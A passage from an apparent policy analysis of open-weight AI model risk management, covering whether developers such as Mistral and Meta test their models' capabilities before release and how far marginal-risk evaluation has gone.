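But they put more weight on whether companies test at all, which the five models cannot show. They reported that Mistral had published only a method for filtering what users type, without further testing of what its models could do, and that Meta had released its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own framework. Two companies with identical wording could therefore treat C differently if one of them never fine-tuned it to see what it could do. Meta's April 2026 framework now promises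 a report on each major release, although Muse Spark Open came out before its full report.

The first *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, recorded a high-level consensus in favour of marginal risk. That consensus does not extend to B, because people can agree to measure added risk and still dispute the baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* found that most evaluations still lack systematic comparisons of marginal risk, so for most real models nobody has the two figures that B's verdict depends on.
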